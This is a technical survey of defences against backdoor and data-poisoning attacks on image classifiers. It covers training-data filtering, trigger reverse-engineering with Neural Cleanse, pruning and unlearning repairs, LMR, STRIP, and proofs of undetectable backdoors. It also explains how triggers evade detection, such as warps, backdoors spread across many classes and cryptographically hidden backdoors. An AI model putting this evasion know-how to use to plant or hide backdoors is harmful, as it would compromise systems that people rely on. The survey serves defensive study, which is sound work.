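Filtering requires two rounds of training, one to obtain the features and one to replace the network, while Anti-Backdoor Learning works within a single round. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each time poisoning 10% of the images, and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. A trigger that always appears with one label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a cat. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

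On its own, a low loss is a poor guide, because many clean images are also easy. Li and colleagues widen the gap by changing the loss function for the first 20 of 100 passes. With ℓ for an image's ordinary loss and γ for a threshold of 0.5, the network minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

This is the ordinary loss above the threshold. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls below it because the network learns them so quickly. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Training lowers the loss on the other 99% for the remaining passes and raises it on the set-aside images, which breaks the link between trigger and label. The defender doesn't need to find all the poisoned images, because they share a trigger and unlearning it on some weakens it for the rest.

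Without using any trusted images, the defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. Attacks with blended triggers still succeeded 16.2% of the time, perhaps because clean photographs contain similar patterns. With 70% of the data poisoned, the defence worked only against BadNets, and the other three attacks tested still succeeded 29% to 69% of the time. Accuracy on clean images averaged 84.8%, against 89.1% for a model trained on clean data, though Li and colleagues describe the two as nearly equal. They used random cropping and flipping, which can weaken a trigger, only when training the defended models, so some of the improvement may come from that.

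Very small attacks are a more basic problem. Setting aside 1% of CIFAR-10 for unlearning means setting aside 500 images, but Narcissus needs only 25 poisoned images. Even if all 25 had the lowest loss in the dataset, 95% of the images set aside would be clean.

### Learning features without labels

A network connects a trigger to a label because it learns features and labels together. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) separates feature learning from label learning in three stages.

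The first stage discards all labels and trains the feature layers by self-supervised learning. The network is given two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image and learns to produce similar features for both. Cropping and recolouring damage many triggers, and without labels the network cannot learn to link a trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The features of a stop sign with a trigger sticker therefore end up close to those of other stop signs, even though the image is labelled "speed limit".

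In the second stage they freeze those layers and train only the final classifier, using the labels. A mislabelled image now has a high loss, because its features don't match its label. They keep the labels for the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. In the third stage they discard the other labels and fine-tune the whole network on both halves, using a method that can learn from unlabelled images.

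Here, low loss is a sign that an image is clean, whereas in Anti-Backdoor Learning it is a sign that the image is poisoned. In ordinary training, poisoned images have a low loss because the network has learned the trigger. When features are learned separately, the network has not learned the trigger, so the wrong label gives a poisoned image a high loss.

On CIFAR-10, decoupling cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 1.0% and that of WaNet from 98.6% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell by two to three points. It also worked against the label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled, although clean accuracy fell by five points in one version. Most of the protection comes from the first stage. When Huang and colleagues replaced that stage with ordinary supervised training and kept the rest, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time.

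Huang and colleagues also tried one adaptive attack. The attacker had access to all the clean data and optimised a trigger covering the entire image so that poisoned images would cluster together even under self-supervised learning. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against an undefended network and 1.0% of the time against the defence. It probably failed against the defence because the attacker optimised the trigger on one trained network and the defender trained another from a new random start. Huang and colleagues did not test attacks designed for self-supervised learning, so the result covers only part of what an informed attacker could try.

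### A backdoor planted by the defender

The proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) leaves the attacker's trigger in the training data and adds a stronger one. The defender picks a secret trigger and a reversible rule for changing labels, such as adding one to each class number. If cats are class 3, the defender adds the secret trigger to some cat images and labels them 4, then does the same for every other class. When the trained network is used, the system puts the secret trigger on every incoming image and subtracts one from the class number the network predicts.

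An image that carries the attacker's trigger then carries the defender's as well, and the defence works if the defender's trigger overrides the attacker's. The defender has advantages because this trigger can be large and frequent and does not need to be hidden. The label rule also forces the network to keep using the image's content, since it cannot output "one class above cat" without recognising the cat.

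This method needs some trusted images. If the defender applied the rule to a poisoned image with target label t, the image would carry both triggers and the label t + 1. The network would learn to associate the two triggers with t + 1, and subtracting one from its prediction would give t, the attacker's target label.

### Finding images that can be trusted

Many other defences also rely on a small set of clean images, and can fail if even a few poisoned images get into it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested several of these defences with contaminated sets in *META-SIFT*. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when given 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. With eight poisoned images in a thousand, a method for removing backdoors left an attack success rate of 82%, compared with 13% when the set was clean.

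Choosing the images that look most typical of their class does not reliably exclude poisoned ones. One filter selected the images closest to a reconstructed example of each class. Against the Narcissus attack, every image it selected was poisoned, whereas a random selection would have been 90% clean. This makes sense because the Narcissus trigger makes an image look more typical of its class.

Meta-Sift searches for the split of a dataset in which a network trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. If one part is clean and the other poisoned, the loss should be high, because the predictions of a network trained on clean images will differ from the poisoned labels. Trying every split is impossible, so the method gives each image a weight that places it partly in each part, then adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats this on slightly altered copies of the images and combines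 the results. The defender needs no trusted images to start with, and can keep only the images most likely to be clean, since less than 1% of a dataset is often enough for another defence.

Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets contained no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. Their reasoning applies best to images with wrong labels. A Narcissus image has the right label, and its trigger lowers a clean network's loss, so there is less reason to expect a high loss to reveal it.

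### A guarantee by majority vote

The evidence for all these methods comes from experiments with known attacks. A partition certificate instead gives a mathematical guarantee that holds for any trigger. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each image independently of the others. The defender then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new image.

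Each image that an attacker inserts or deletes affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for other classes. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from "stop" to "speed limit" and narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 changes "stop" still wins by 106 to 104, and after 45 the two are tied. The attacker therefore cannot change the answer with 44 or fewer insertions or deletions, whichever images they choose.

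Altering an existing image can change two votes instead of one. If the rule assigns images by their content, the altered version may go to a different part, which amounts to one deletion and one insertion. The margin of 45 then covers only about 22 altered images, slightly fewer than the 25 in the Narcissus attack. The certificate would still cover 25 images if the attacker added them instead of altering existing ones.

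The guarantee applies to each incoming image separately, including one with a trigger. If the vote on a triggered stop sign has a margin of 45 and the attacker made at most 45 changes, models trained without the attack would have given the same answer. That answer might still be wrong, for instance because the sticker covers the lettering. A wide margin on the clean sign does not guarantee the result for the same sign with a sticker, because the models vote again on the altered image.

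Splitting the training set lowers accuracy because each model trains on fewer images. If CIFAR-10 is divided into 250 parts, each model gets 200 images, or about 20 per class. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that Levine and Feizi's partition method can certify robustness to only a small number of poisoned images while keeping accuracy competitive. They explain that many features a classifier needs appear in only a few training images, so most of the small models are not trained on them.

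### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Trusted clean images | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | None | Poisoned images dominate the direction of greatest spread |
| Activation Clustering | None, though some help to set a threshold | Poisoned images form their own cluster |
| SPECTRE | None | Poisoned images stand out once clean variation is evened out |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | None | The network learns poisoned images first |
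| Decoupled training | None | The network learns the trigger only with the help of labels |
| PDB | A small set | The defender's trigger overrides the attacker's |
| Meta-Sift | None; it produces a set | A clean network has a high loss on poisoned images |
| Partition certificate | None | The attacker changes few images, and small parts are enough to learn from |

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs an entry in the last column. A trigger, like a cat's ear, is a pattern that appears in some training images and helps to predict a label. Robust statistics can identify corrupt data when the clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a defender cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a pattern was planted.

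They support this with two examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat images in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. In the second, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball, so the ball works as a trigger even though no attacker planted it. They ask whether a detector should flag the cats in hats and, if so, why it shouldn't also flag every other uncommon feature.

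*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes trigger-like patterns that work on models nobody has attacked. Activation Clustering could not tell sets containing images with these patterns from clean sets, and it rated many clean sets as more suspicious.

The argument shows that no method can be right for every possible dataset, but it gives little indication of how hard typical attacks are to detect. It is most convincing for plausible objects in correctly labelled images. It is weaker for a stop sign labelled "speed limit", because a defender who knows what stop signs look like can tell that the label is wrong, using information that the dataset alone does not provide. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a stricter impossibility result, that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly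 trained one. The proof assumes that the attacker controls training, so it does not settle whether someone who only supplies images can do the same.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much one more training image with a feature improves the model's output on other images that have it. If g(k) is the average output when k training images have the feature, its strength is

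s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

As more poisoned images are added to the training set, a model's response to an effective trigger rises from low to high, so at some stage each added image must have a strong effect. If another feature had a stronger effect, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have as much reason to remove it. To estimate these effects, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded how each image's presence changed the results. They then searched for the group of images that most reinforced one another and removed the top-scoring 10% of the dataset. In all eight test attacks, which used patch-like triggers with wrong or correct labels, accuracy on triggered images returned to about 83% to 85%.

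The assumption initially failed in one of the eight. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. However, the researchers found the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which a defender does not have.

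The method can also remove useful data. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed as a strong feature, where each additional picture improves the model considerably. In a clean dataset, a defence that deletes the strongest feature might delete the pictures of that breed.

### Checking labels with another model

One source of outside knowledge is a vision-language model, which has learned from captioned images to judge how well an image matches a description. A defender can use one to check whether each training image fits its label and set aside those that do not. The defender does not need examples of poisoned images or an estimate of how many the training set contains, and the check does not depend on features that the attack has shaped.

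Checking images against their labels should work best on dirty-label attacks, where the two disagree. A clean-label image still matches its label if the trigger is faint or is an ordinary object, such as a hat on a cat. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern when people sorted the images. They were good at spotting changed labels but did little better than chance when the attacker had altered only the image.

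The defender also has to trust the vision-language model that checks the images. These models learn from large web collections, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could cheaply replace pictures in such a collection.

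## Can a backdoor be detected in or removed from a trained model?

A developer who downloads a trained classifier has no training set to filter. They have only the model and, usually, a modest number of clean images with trustworthy labels. They don't know whether there is a trigger, what it looks like, or which class it makes the model predict.

### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every kind of road sign as a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the images. In a network backdoored to do this, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works for all images can be no larger than the trigger.

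The defender takes each class t in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of all other classes to t. The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which determines how far the pattern replaces the image there:

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts m and Δ to minimise

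L(x', t) + λ|m|

over the clean images, where |m| is the sum of all the mask values. The loss L is low when the model assigns the patched images to t, and the other term penalises a patch that covers a lot of the image. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still go to t.

The search gives one mask size per class. Suppose a ten-class model gives the sizes 49, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 57, 58, 60 and 12. The defender checks whether any of them is unusually small:

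1. The median of the ten sizes is 53.5.
2. The median distance from that value is 3.
3. Multiplying 3 by 1.4826 gives 4.45, an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. The smallest mask is 41.5 below the median, and 41.5 / 4.45 gives an anomaly index of about 9.3.

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Here it flags only the class with the mask of 12, since the next smallest mask, 49, has an index of about 1. The index uses medians because one extreme value hardly changes them. If it used the mean and standard deviation, the mask of 12 would distort both, and the index for that class would be below 3.

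Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some classes that the backdoors did not target, including 23 in a model that recognises 1,283 people.

Four of the models had been attacked using BadNets with a white square as the trigger, and the search found a patch in the same position. The other two had been attacked using the Trojan attack, which designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly. For these two, the search found patches that also worked as triggers but differed from the real ones in appearance and position. One had a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481.

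### Why warps and image-wide patterns can escape

A blended trigger fits the formula for x', with m equal to the blend ratio at every pixel. But at a ratio of 0.1 on a 32 × 32 image, the mask values add up to about 102, which is more than the total for any mask in the example. The search might still find a smaller patch that activates the same backdoor, as it did for the Trojan models, but such a patch isn't guaranteed to exist.

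Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger size by enlarging a solid square on road signs. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask no longer stood out. The limit was higher for the face model, at 39%, because it has more classes. With more classes, a class without a backdoor needs a larger patch, so a large trigger can still be small by comparison.

A warp does not fit the formula because it moves the image's content, so the new value of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. The same warp may darken a given pixel in one photograph and brighten it in another, which no fixed Δ can do. The noise mode in WaNet's training also removes some of the accidental patches that the search could otherwise find. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make the general point that such methods assume a static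 pattern in the pixels and miss triggers such as a change of image style.

An attacker can also keep the patch small and interfere with the comparison between classes by putting backdoors into many of them. When Wang and colleagues put separate backdoors into more than eight of the 43 road-sign classes, the small masks were too common to count as outliers. The search still recovered each trigger, so a person looking through the masks might have noticed them. Finding a backdoor that works only on images of one class requires searching every pair of source and target classes, which for ten classes means 90 searches instead of ten.

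### Removing the neurons behind the backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but may have no replacement and no training data to build one. Many defences are therefore designed to repair the model.

This would be easier with the trigger in hand. The defender could run the same images through the network with and without it and see which neurons react. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use this difference as the ideal measure of a neuron's part in the backdoor:

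change in neuron i = average of fᵢ(T(x)) − fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ is the neuron's output and T adds the trigger. Pruning the neurons with the largest changes should remove the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't have the trigger has to identify those neurons in some other way.

Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images, because these may be there to detect the trigger. The defender removes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the network, training it a little further on clean images to recover lost accuracy. The method relies on the backdoor having its own neurons. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features, pruning either misses it or damages the model. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell rapidly when they tried the method on their road-sign model.

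Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. The defender first finds the small changes that most increase the loss on clean images. This assumes that backdoor neurons push the output so strongly towards the target class that a small change can activate them even without the trigger. The defender then gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, adjusts these values so that the loss stays low despite the changes, and removes the neurons whose values end up near zero.

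Channel-Lipschitz pruning needs no images. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A faint trigger can change the final answer only if the network magnifies it, so the method is based on the assumption that the channels involved have unusually large constants. The defender uses each channel's weights to estimate an upper limit on its constant, then removes the channels whose limits are far above the average for their layer. The Grond attack is designed to evade this kind of pruning.

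Iwahana and colleagues report that existing ways of choosing which neurons to prune often agree poorly with how much the real trigger changes each neuron's activation. A trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse gives a more direct estimate of that change. Wang and colleagues used a recovered trigger to rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer of their road-sign model. Pruning 30% of them brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of these neurons were enough for the backdoor to work, but removing only those did not stop it, because networks are so redundant.

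### Retraining the network to ignore the trigger

Fine-tuning on clean images alone may do little to remove a backdoor, because the images do not contain the trigger and so the training does not penalise the network's response to it. After one pass of this training, the four BadNets models that Wang and colleagues tested still had attack success rates above 93%.

Unlearning retrains the network on images of which 20% carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to learn to classify images correctly despite the trigger. One pass of this training reduced the attack success rate to at most 6.7% in all six models. Most of these tests used a tenth of the original training data, which is more than many developers would have.

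I-BAU combines the search and the unlearning in a single minimax problem. With θ for the network's weights, the defender solves

min over θ of max over δ of the average of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

where δ is a pattern within a norm bound. In the inner step, the defender finds the one pattern that most increases the loss when added to all the clean images. In the outer step, the defender adjusts the weights so that the images keep their correct labels despite that pattern, taking into account how the worst pattern would change in response. The two steps then repeat. This does not require finding the target class or a small mask, but it assumes that some added pattern within the bound reveals the same weakness as the real trigger.

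Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses a second network as a teacher, usually a copy of the suspect model that the defender has fine-tuned on clean images. The defender then trains the suspect model to classify clean images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise how strongly each layer responds at each position in the image. This should weaken responses that only the backdoor depends on, as long as the backdoor is weaker in the teacher than in the suspect model.

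All these repairs except channel-Lipschitz pruning depend on clean images. A few poisoned images among them can spoil the repair, as happened in the *Meta-Sift* experiments.

### Repair methods from 2025 and 2026

Iwahana and colleagues move the search for a trigger from the pixels to the features. Let φ(x) be the features just before the final layer, and w_k the weights that turn them into the score for class k. Leaving out constant terms, the defender looks for the shortest vector s_k such that

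(w_k − w_j) · (φ(x) + s_k) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image x. Adding s_k to the features therefore gives class k at least as high a score as any other class. Neural Cleanse has to search by trial and adjustment and may settle on a poor patch, but this is a convex problem, for which standard software can find the best solution.

If one class needs an unusually short vector, the defender treats it as the target and fine-tunes the model to keep the correct labels even when that vector is added. A warp is no harder to handle than a sticker, provided it shifts the features of different images in a similar way. Because the condition applies to every clean image, a single unusual one can determine how long the vector has to be. Iwahana and colleagues report that their method removes backdoors better than existing methods on CIFAR-10, road signs and a reduced version of ImageNet.

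Logit-margin repulsion (LMR) works directly with the scores, also called logits. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues first identify the target class by training the model to get clean images wrong. This suppresses the model's ordinary features but largely spares the backdoor, so the model starts to favour the target class. They report that this step found the right class in every test.

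They then train the model to keep that class's score well below the highest other score. With z for the scores and c for the suspected class, each clean image from another class adds the penalty

max(0, z_c − highest other score + 3)

In an invented example, a stop sign scores 8 for "stop" and 6 for "speed limit", the suspected class. The gap is 2, which is 1 short of the target of 3, so the penalty is 1. A trigger that adds 2.5 to the "speed limit" score changes the answer when the gap is 2, but not when it is 3. A trigger that adds 4 could still succeed, because the penalty only controls the scores on clean images.

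Another term keeps the correct class's score above the highest score among the other classes. The defender then removes the features whose weights for the suspected class changed most during this training, and fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy on that class.

One experiment suggests that a larger margin makes the defence more effective. Yang and colleagues trained slowly on very few images, so that a BadNets attack still succeeded 92.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty for the suspected class, the success rate was 69.6% for a margin of 1 and 4.8% for a margin of 10. Adding the further term reduced it to 0.7%.

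Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, LMR cut the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, while Fine-Pruning, NAD and I-BAU left average success rates of 16% to 25%. Every defence had the same small set of clean images, but Yang and colleagues give two sizes for it: about 1% of the training set (500 images) in one place and 1% of the test set (100 images) in another. All the attacks were older, so the results do not cover an attacker who expects LMR and trains for a larger boost to the target score.

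They also tested conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until someone compresses the model to make it smaller or faster. One such model had an attack success rate of 0.4% as delivered and 99.99% after the user pruned half of it. A search for a working trigger would have found almost nothing in the delivered model. Applying LMR before compression reduced the later success rate to 1.5%.

| Method | Main assumption | Clean images |
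|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | A small, fixed patch activates the backdoor | Usually 10% of the training set in its tests |
| Fine-Pruning | Backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images | A small set; 1% in the LMR tests |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Small weight changes set off backdoor neurons | A small set |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | Backdoor channels magnify changes unusually strongly | None |
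| NAD | The teacher has lost most of the backdoor | A small set; 1% in the LMR tests |
| I-BAU | An added pattern exposes the same weakness as the trigger | A small set; 1% in the LMR tests |
| Feature-shift repair (Iwahana and colleagues) | The trigger shifts all images' features in a similar way | A small set |
| LMR | There is one target class, and a wider margin outweighs the trigger | About 1%; ten images were enough in some tests |

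### Does the backdoor go when the trigger stops working?

Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate of the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other patterns still worked on the repaired model. They propose that the trigger moves an image's features into a region that the network assigns to the target class, and that many different pixel changes could move them there.

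To find such changes, they averaged the features of images with and without the original trigger. The difference between the averages gives a direction d in feature space. For each test image, they then searched within a norm bound for an altered version x' that maximised

−L(f(x'), t) + β φ(x') · d

The first term rewards assigning the image to the target class, and the second rewards moving its features in the direction the original trigger moves them. This alternative trigger is computed separately for each image.

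CIFAR-10 models were repaired with NAD and with BAN, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. BAN used 5% of the training data, and NAD's teacher was a separate network trained on clean data. The table gives attack success rates after the repairs.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
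|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

With ten classes, chance would give a success rate of about 10%. Seven of the eight repairs would therefore look complete if tested only with the original trigger.

However, the search adjusts each image separately to reach a chosen class, so the high rates may come from adversarial examples, which do not need a backdoor. Before any repair, a standard adversarial attack without the direction d sent 98.2% of images to the target class in the BadNets model, using changes of at most 8 levels out of 255. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers did nothing to clean models, but they do not report running the targeted searches on clean models. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how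 much of the 63% to 87% comes from a surviving backdoor.

In an unrepaired BadNets model, moving the features of clean images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to almost 100%. This is evidence that d captures something about the backdoor, but it doesn't show what d does after the repair. The search also rewards movement along d, so finding such movement in its results is only weak evidence that the repaired model still depends on d.

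The Neural Cleanse experiments give clearer evidence that stopping one trigger can leave another working. Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one of the Trojan models, using the recovered trigger to choose which ones. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Both triggers were fixed patterns, and the attacker had planted one of them, so ordinary adversarial examples cannot explain the result.

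A successful repair must therefore leave the original trigger with a low success rate, but a low rate alone does not show that the repair worked. A stronger test would also search the repaired model for other triggers and run the same search on a clean model with the same design. The repair would look incomplete if it were much easier to make the repaired model predict the target class than to make the clean model do so.

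### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these methods rely on some trace that known backdoors leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can sometimes avoid leaving any usable trace. The trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. An attacker with the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing.

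One version of the proof covers a defender who can only send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and sets the classifier's output if the signature is valid.

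This works with any classifier, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptography assumes. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender who inspects the weights can easily find the checker.

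The stronger version lets the defender see all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Properly drawn weights have the same variance in every direction, but the attacker's vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. A small change to the input along that direction therefore affects many neurons at once.

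Finding the direction is a case of sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve at suitable settings. A related construction, for networks that use cosine functions, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If these assumptions hold, even Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE cannot detect the backdoors, and no efficient test can detect every backdoor in every kind of model.

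The stronger proof does not extend to an ordinary image classifier. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. The proof also covers only one layer, so it doesn't account for how a network with many layers changes the signal passing through it.

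A backdoor can also be undetectable without being useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker can with it.

Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the attacker a provable advantage. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that never stretch or shrink differences too much. If the compression is strong, even a defender with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. Unlike a trigger, the secret pattern changes the image greatly but leaves the network's output almost the same.

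Eggen and colleagues come closer to practice by using ResNet and Vision Transformer models, two common designs for image classifiers. They find a direction in the model's features that separates a source class from a target class, and strengthen the model's response along it by changing only the output layer's weights. They then compute a trigger that pushes images in that direction. Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and three other defences failed to neutralise the backdoor without ruining the model. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. Neural Cleanse normally searches for a patch that works on all classes, so its failure against a backdoor for one source class is weak evidence for the conjecture.

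In all these constructions, the attacker trains the model or edits its weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only supplies data is less able to hide a backdoor. If the model learns the rule that defines the trigger only from the labels of the training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and recover the rule.

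The proof applies to any kind of network, though Kaneko's experiments use language models. It does not cover attacks that use a secret to optimise the poisoned inputs. It concerns recovering the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also requires examples that a defender who has never seen a triggered image does not have.

### What retraining and input processing can still achieve

Further training can fail to disrupt a backdoor that nobody can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The training algorithm uses the gradient to change the weights, so further training leaves this network unchanged. A developer would probably notice that, and could train a new network instead. The paper leaves open whether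 the backdoors hidden in random weights can also survive retraining.

When a customer outsources only the computation, the trainer can prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer must also supply or verify the random numbers, since the attacker may have tampered only with those. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the algorithm.

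Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the incoming image, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If a trigger changes the image much less than the noise does, the averages with and without the trigger will be almost the same, even if the backdoor is undetectable. However, more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

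Smoothing also does not ensure that the shared answer is correct. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can make the model wrong about a chosen input and everything near it, while hardly changing the model's overall accuracy. Averaging over nearby inputs then returns the wrong answer.

Their alternative is to run the model on random inputs that are related to the original input but may be far from it. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user picks a random number such as 7, has the program compute 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then has it add the two answers. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost always 50, without knowing which inputs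 the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods can remove backdoors from classifiers and other models without detecting them when the true labels are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. The addition example works because arithmetic relates the answer for one pair of numbers to the answers for others. Nobody has a comparable rule for working out a photograph's label from those of other, randomly chosen photographs.

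## Can images carrying a trigger be caught when they reach the model?

A company that sends its pictures to a classifier on someone else's server cannot examine the training images or weights, but it can test each picture before relying on the answer. One advantage over searching a model for an unknown trigger is that, during an attack, the trigger is in the picture. The company can alter the picture and see whether the answer changes, or try to remove the trigger and classify what is left.

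### Blending in other pictures

A sticker that makes a model classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign has to outweigh everything else in the image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect the sticker. It blends the incoming image with many clean pictures, one at a time. Blending obscures the content of an ordinary image, so the model's predictions become uncertain. If the image has a sticker, the model keeps predicting the target class.

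They measure how unsure the model is by its entropy. If the model gives class i a probability of pᵢ on the n-th blend, the entropy of that blend is

Hₙ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the score of the incoming image is the average over all N blends:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class, and with four classes it is at most 2 bits. The table shows an invented example with four classes and three blends.

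| Blend | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with sticker | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% stop, 50% yield | 1.00 | 100% speed limit | 0.00 |
| 2 | 50% stop, 25% yield, 25% speed limit | 1.50 | 99% speed limit, 1% stop | 0.08 |
| 3 | 25% for each class | 2.00 | 97% speed limit, 3% stop | 0.19 |
| Average | | 1.50 | | 0.09 |

STRIP flags an image if its score is below a cut-off. The defender has no triggered images to set the cut-off with, so Gao and colleagues score a set of clean images, fit a bell curve to the scores, and choose the cut-off that would wrongly flag, say, 1% of clean images. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images scored 0.97 on average and the 1% cut-off was 0.28. None of the 2,000 triggered images they tested scored above it.

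The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, so it misses disagreement between blends. If a model confidently called one blend "stop" and the next "yield", both entropies would be zero and the image would look suspicious. Li and colleagues describe STRIP as averaging the probabilities before taking the entropy, which would give this image a score of 1. The two versions agree when blending makes the model unsure, as it usually did in Gao and colleagues' tests.

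The check is quick. On road signs, it needed only ten blends and took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification. However, it needs the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only a label.

### Triggers that do not survive blending

STRIP can detect faint triggers. Gao and colleagues made a small trigger 90% transparent, and STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images with its cut-off set to wrongly flag 0.5% of clean images. It also caught a Hello Kitty pattern covering the whole image at 70% transparency. When STRIP superimposes another picture on the image, such patterns lose contrast but stay in place.

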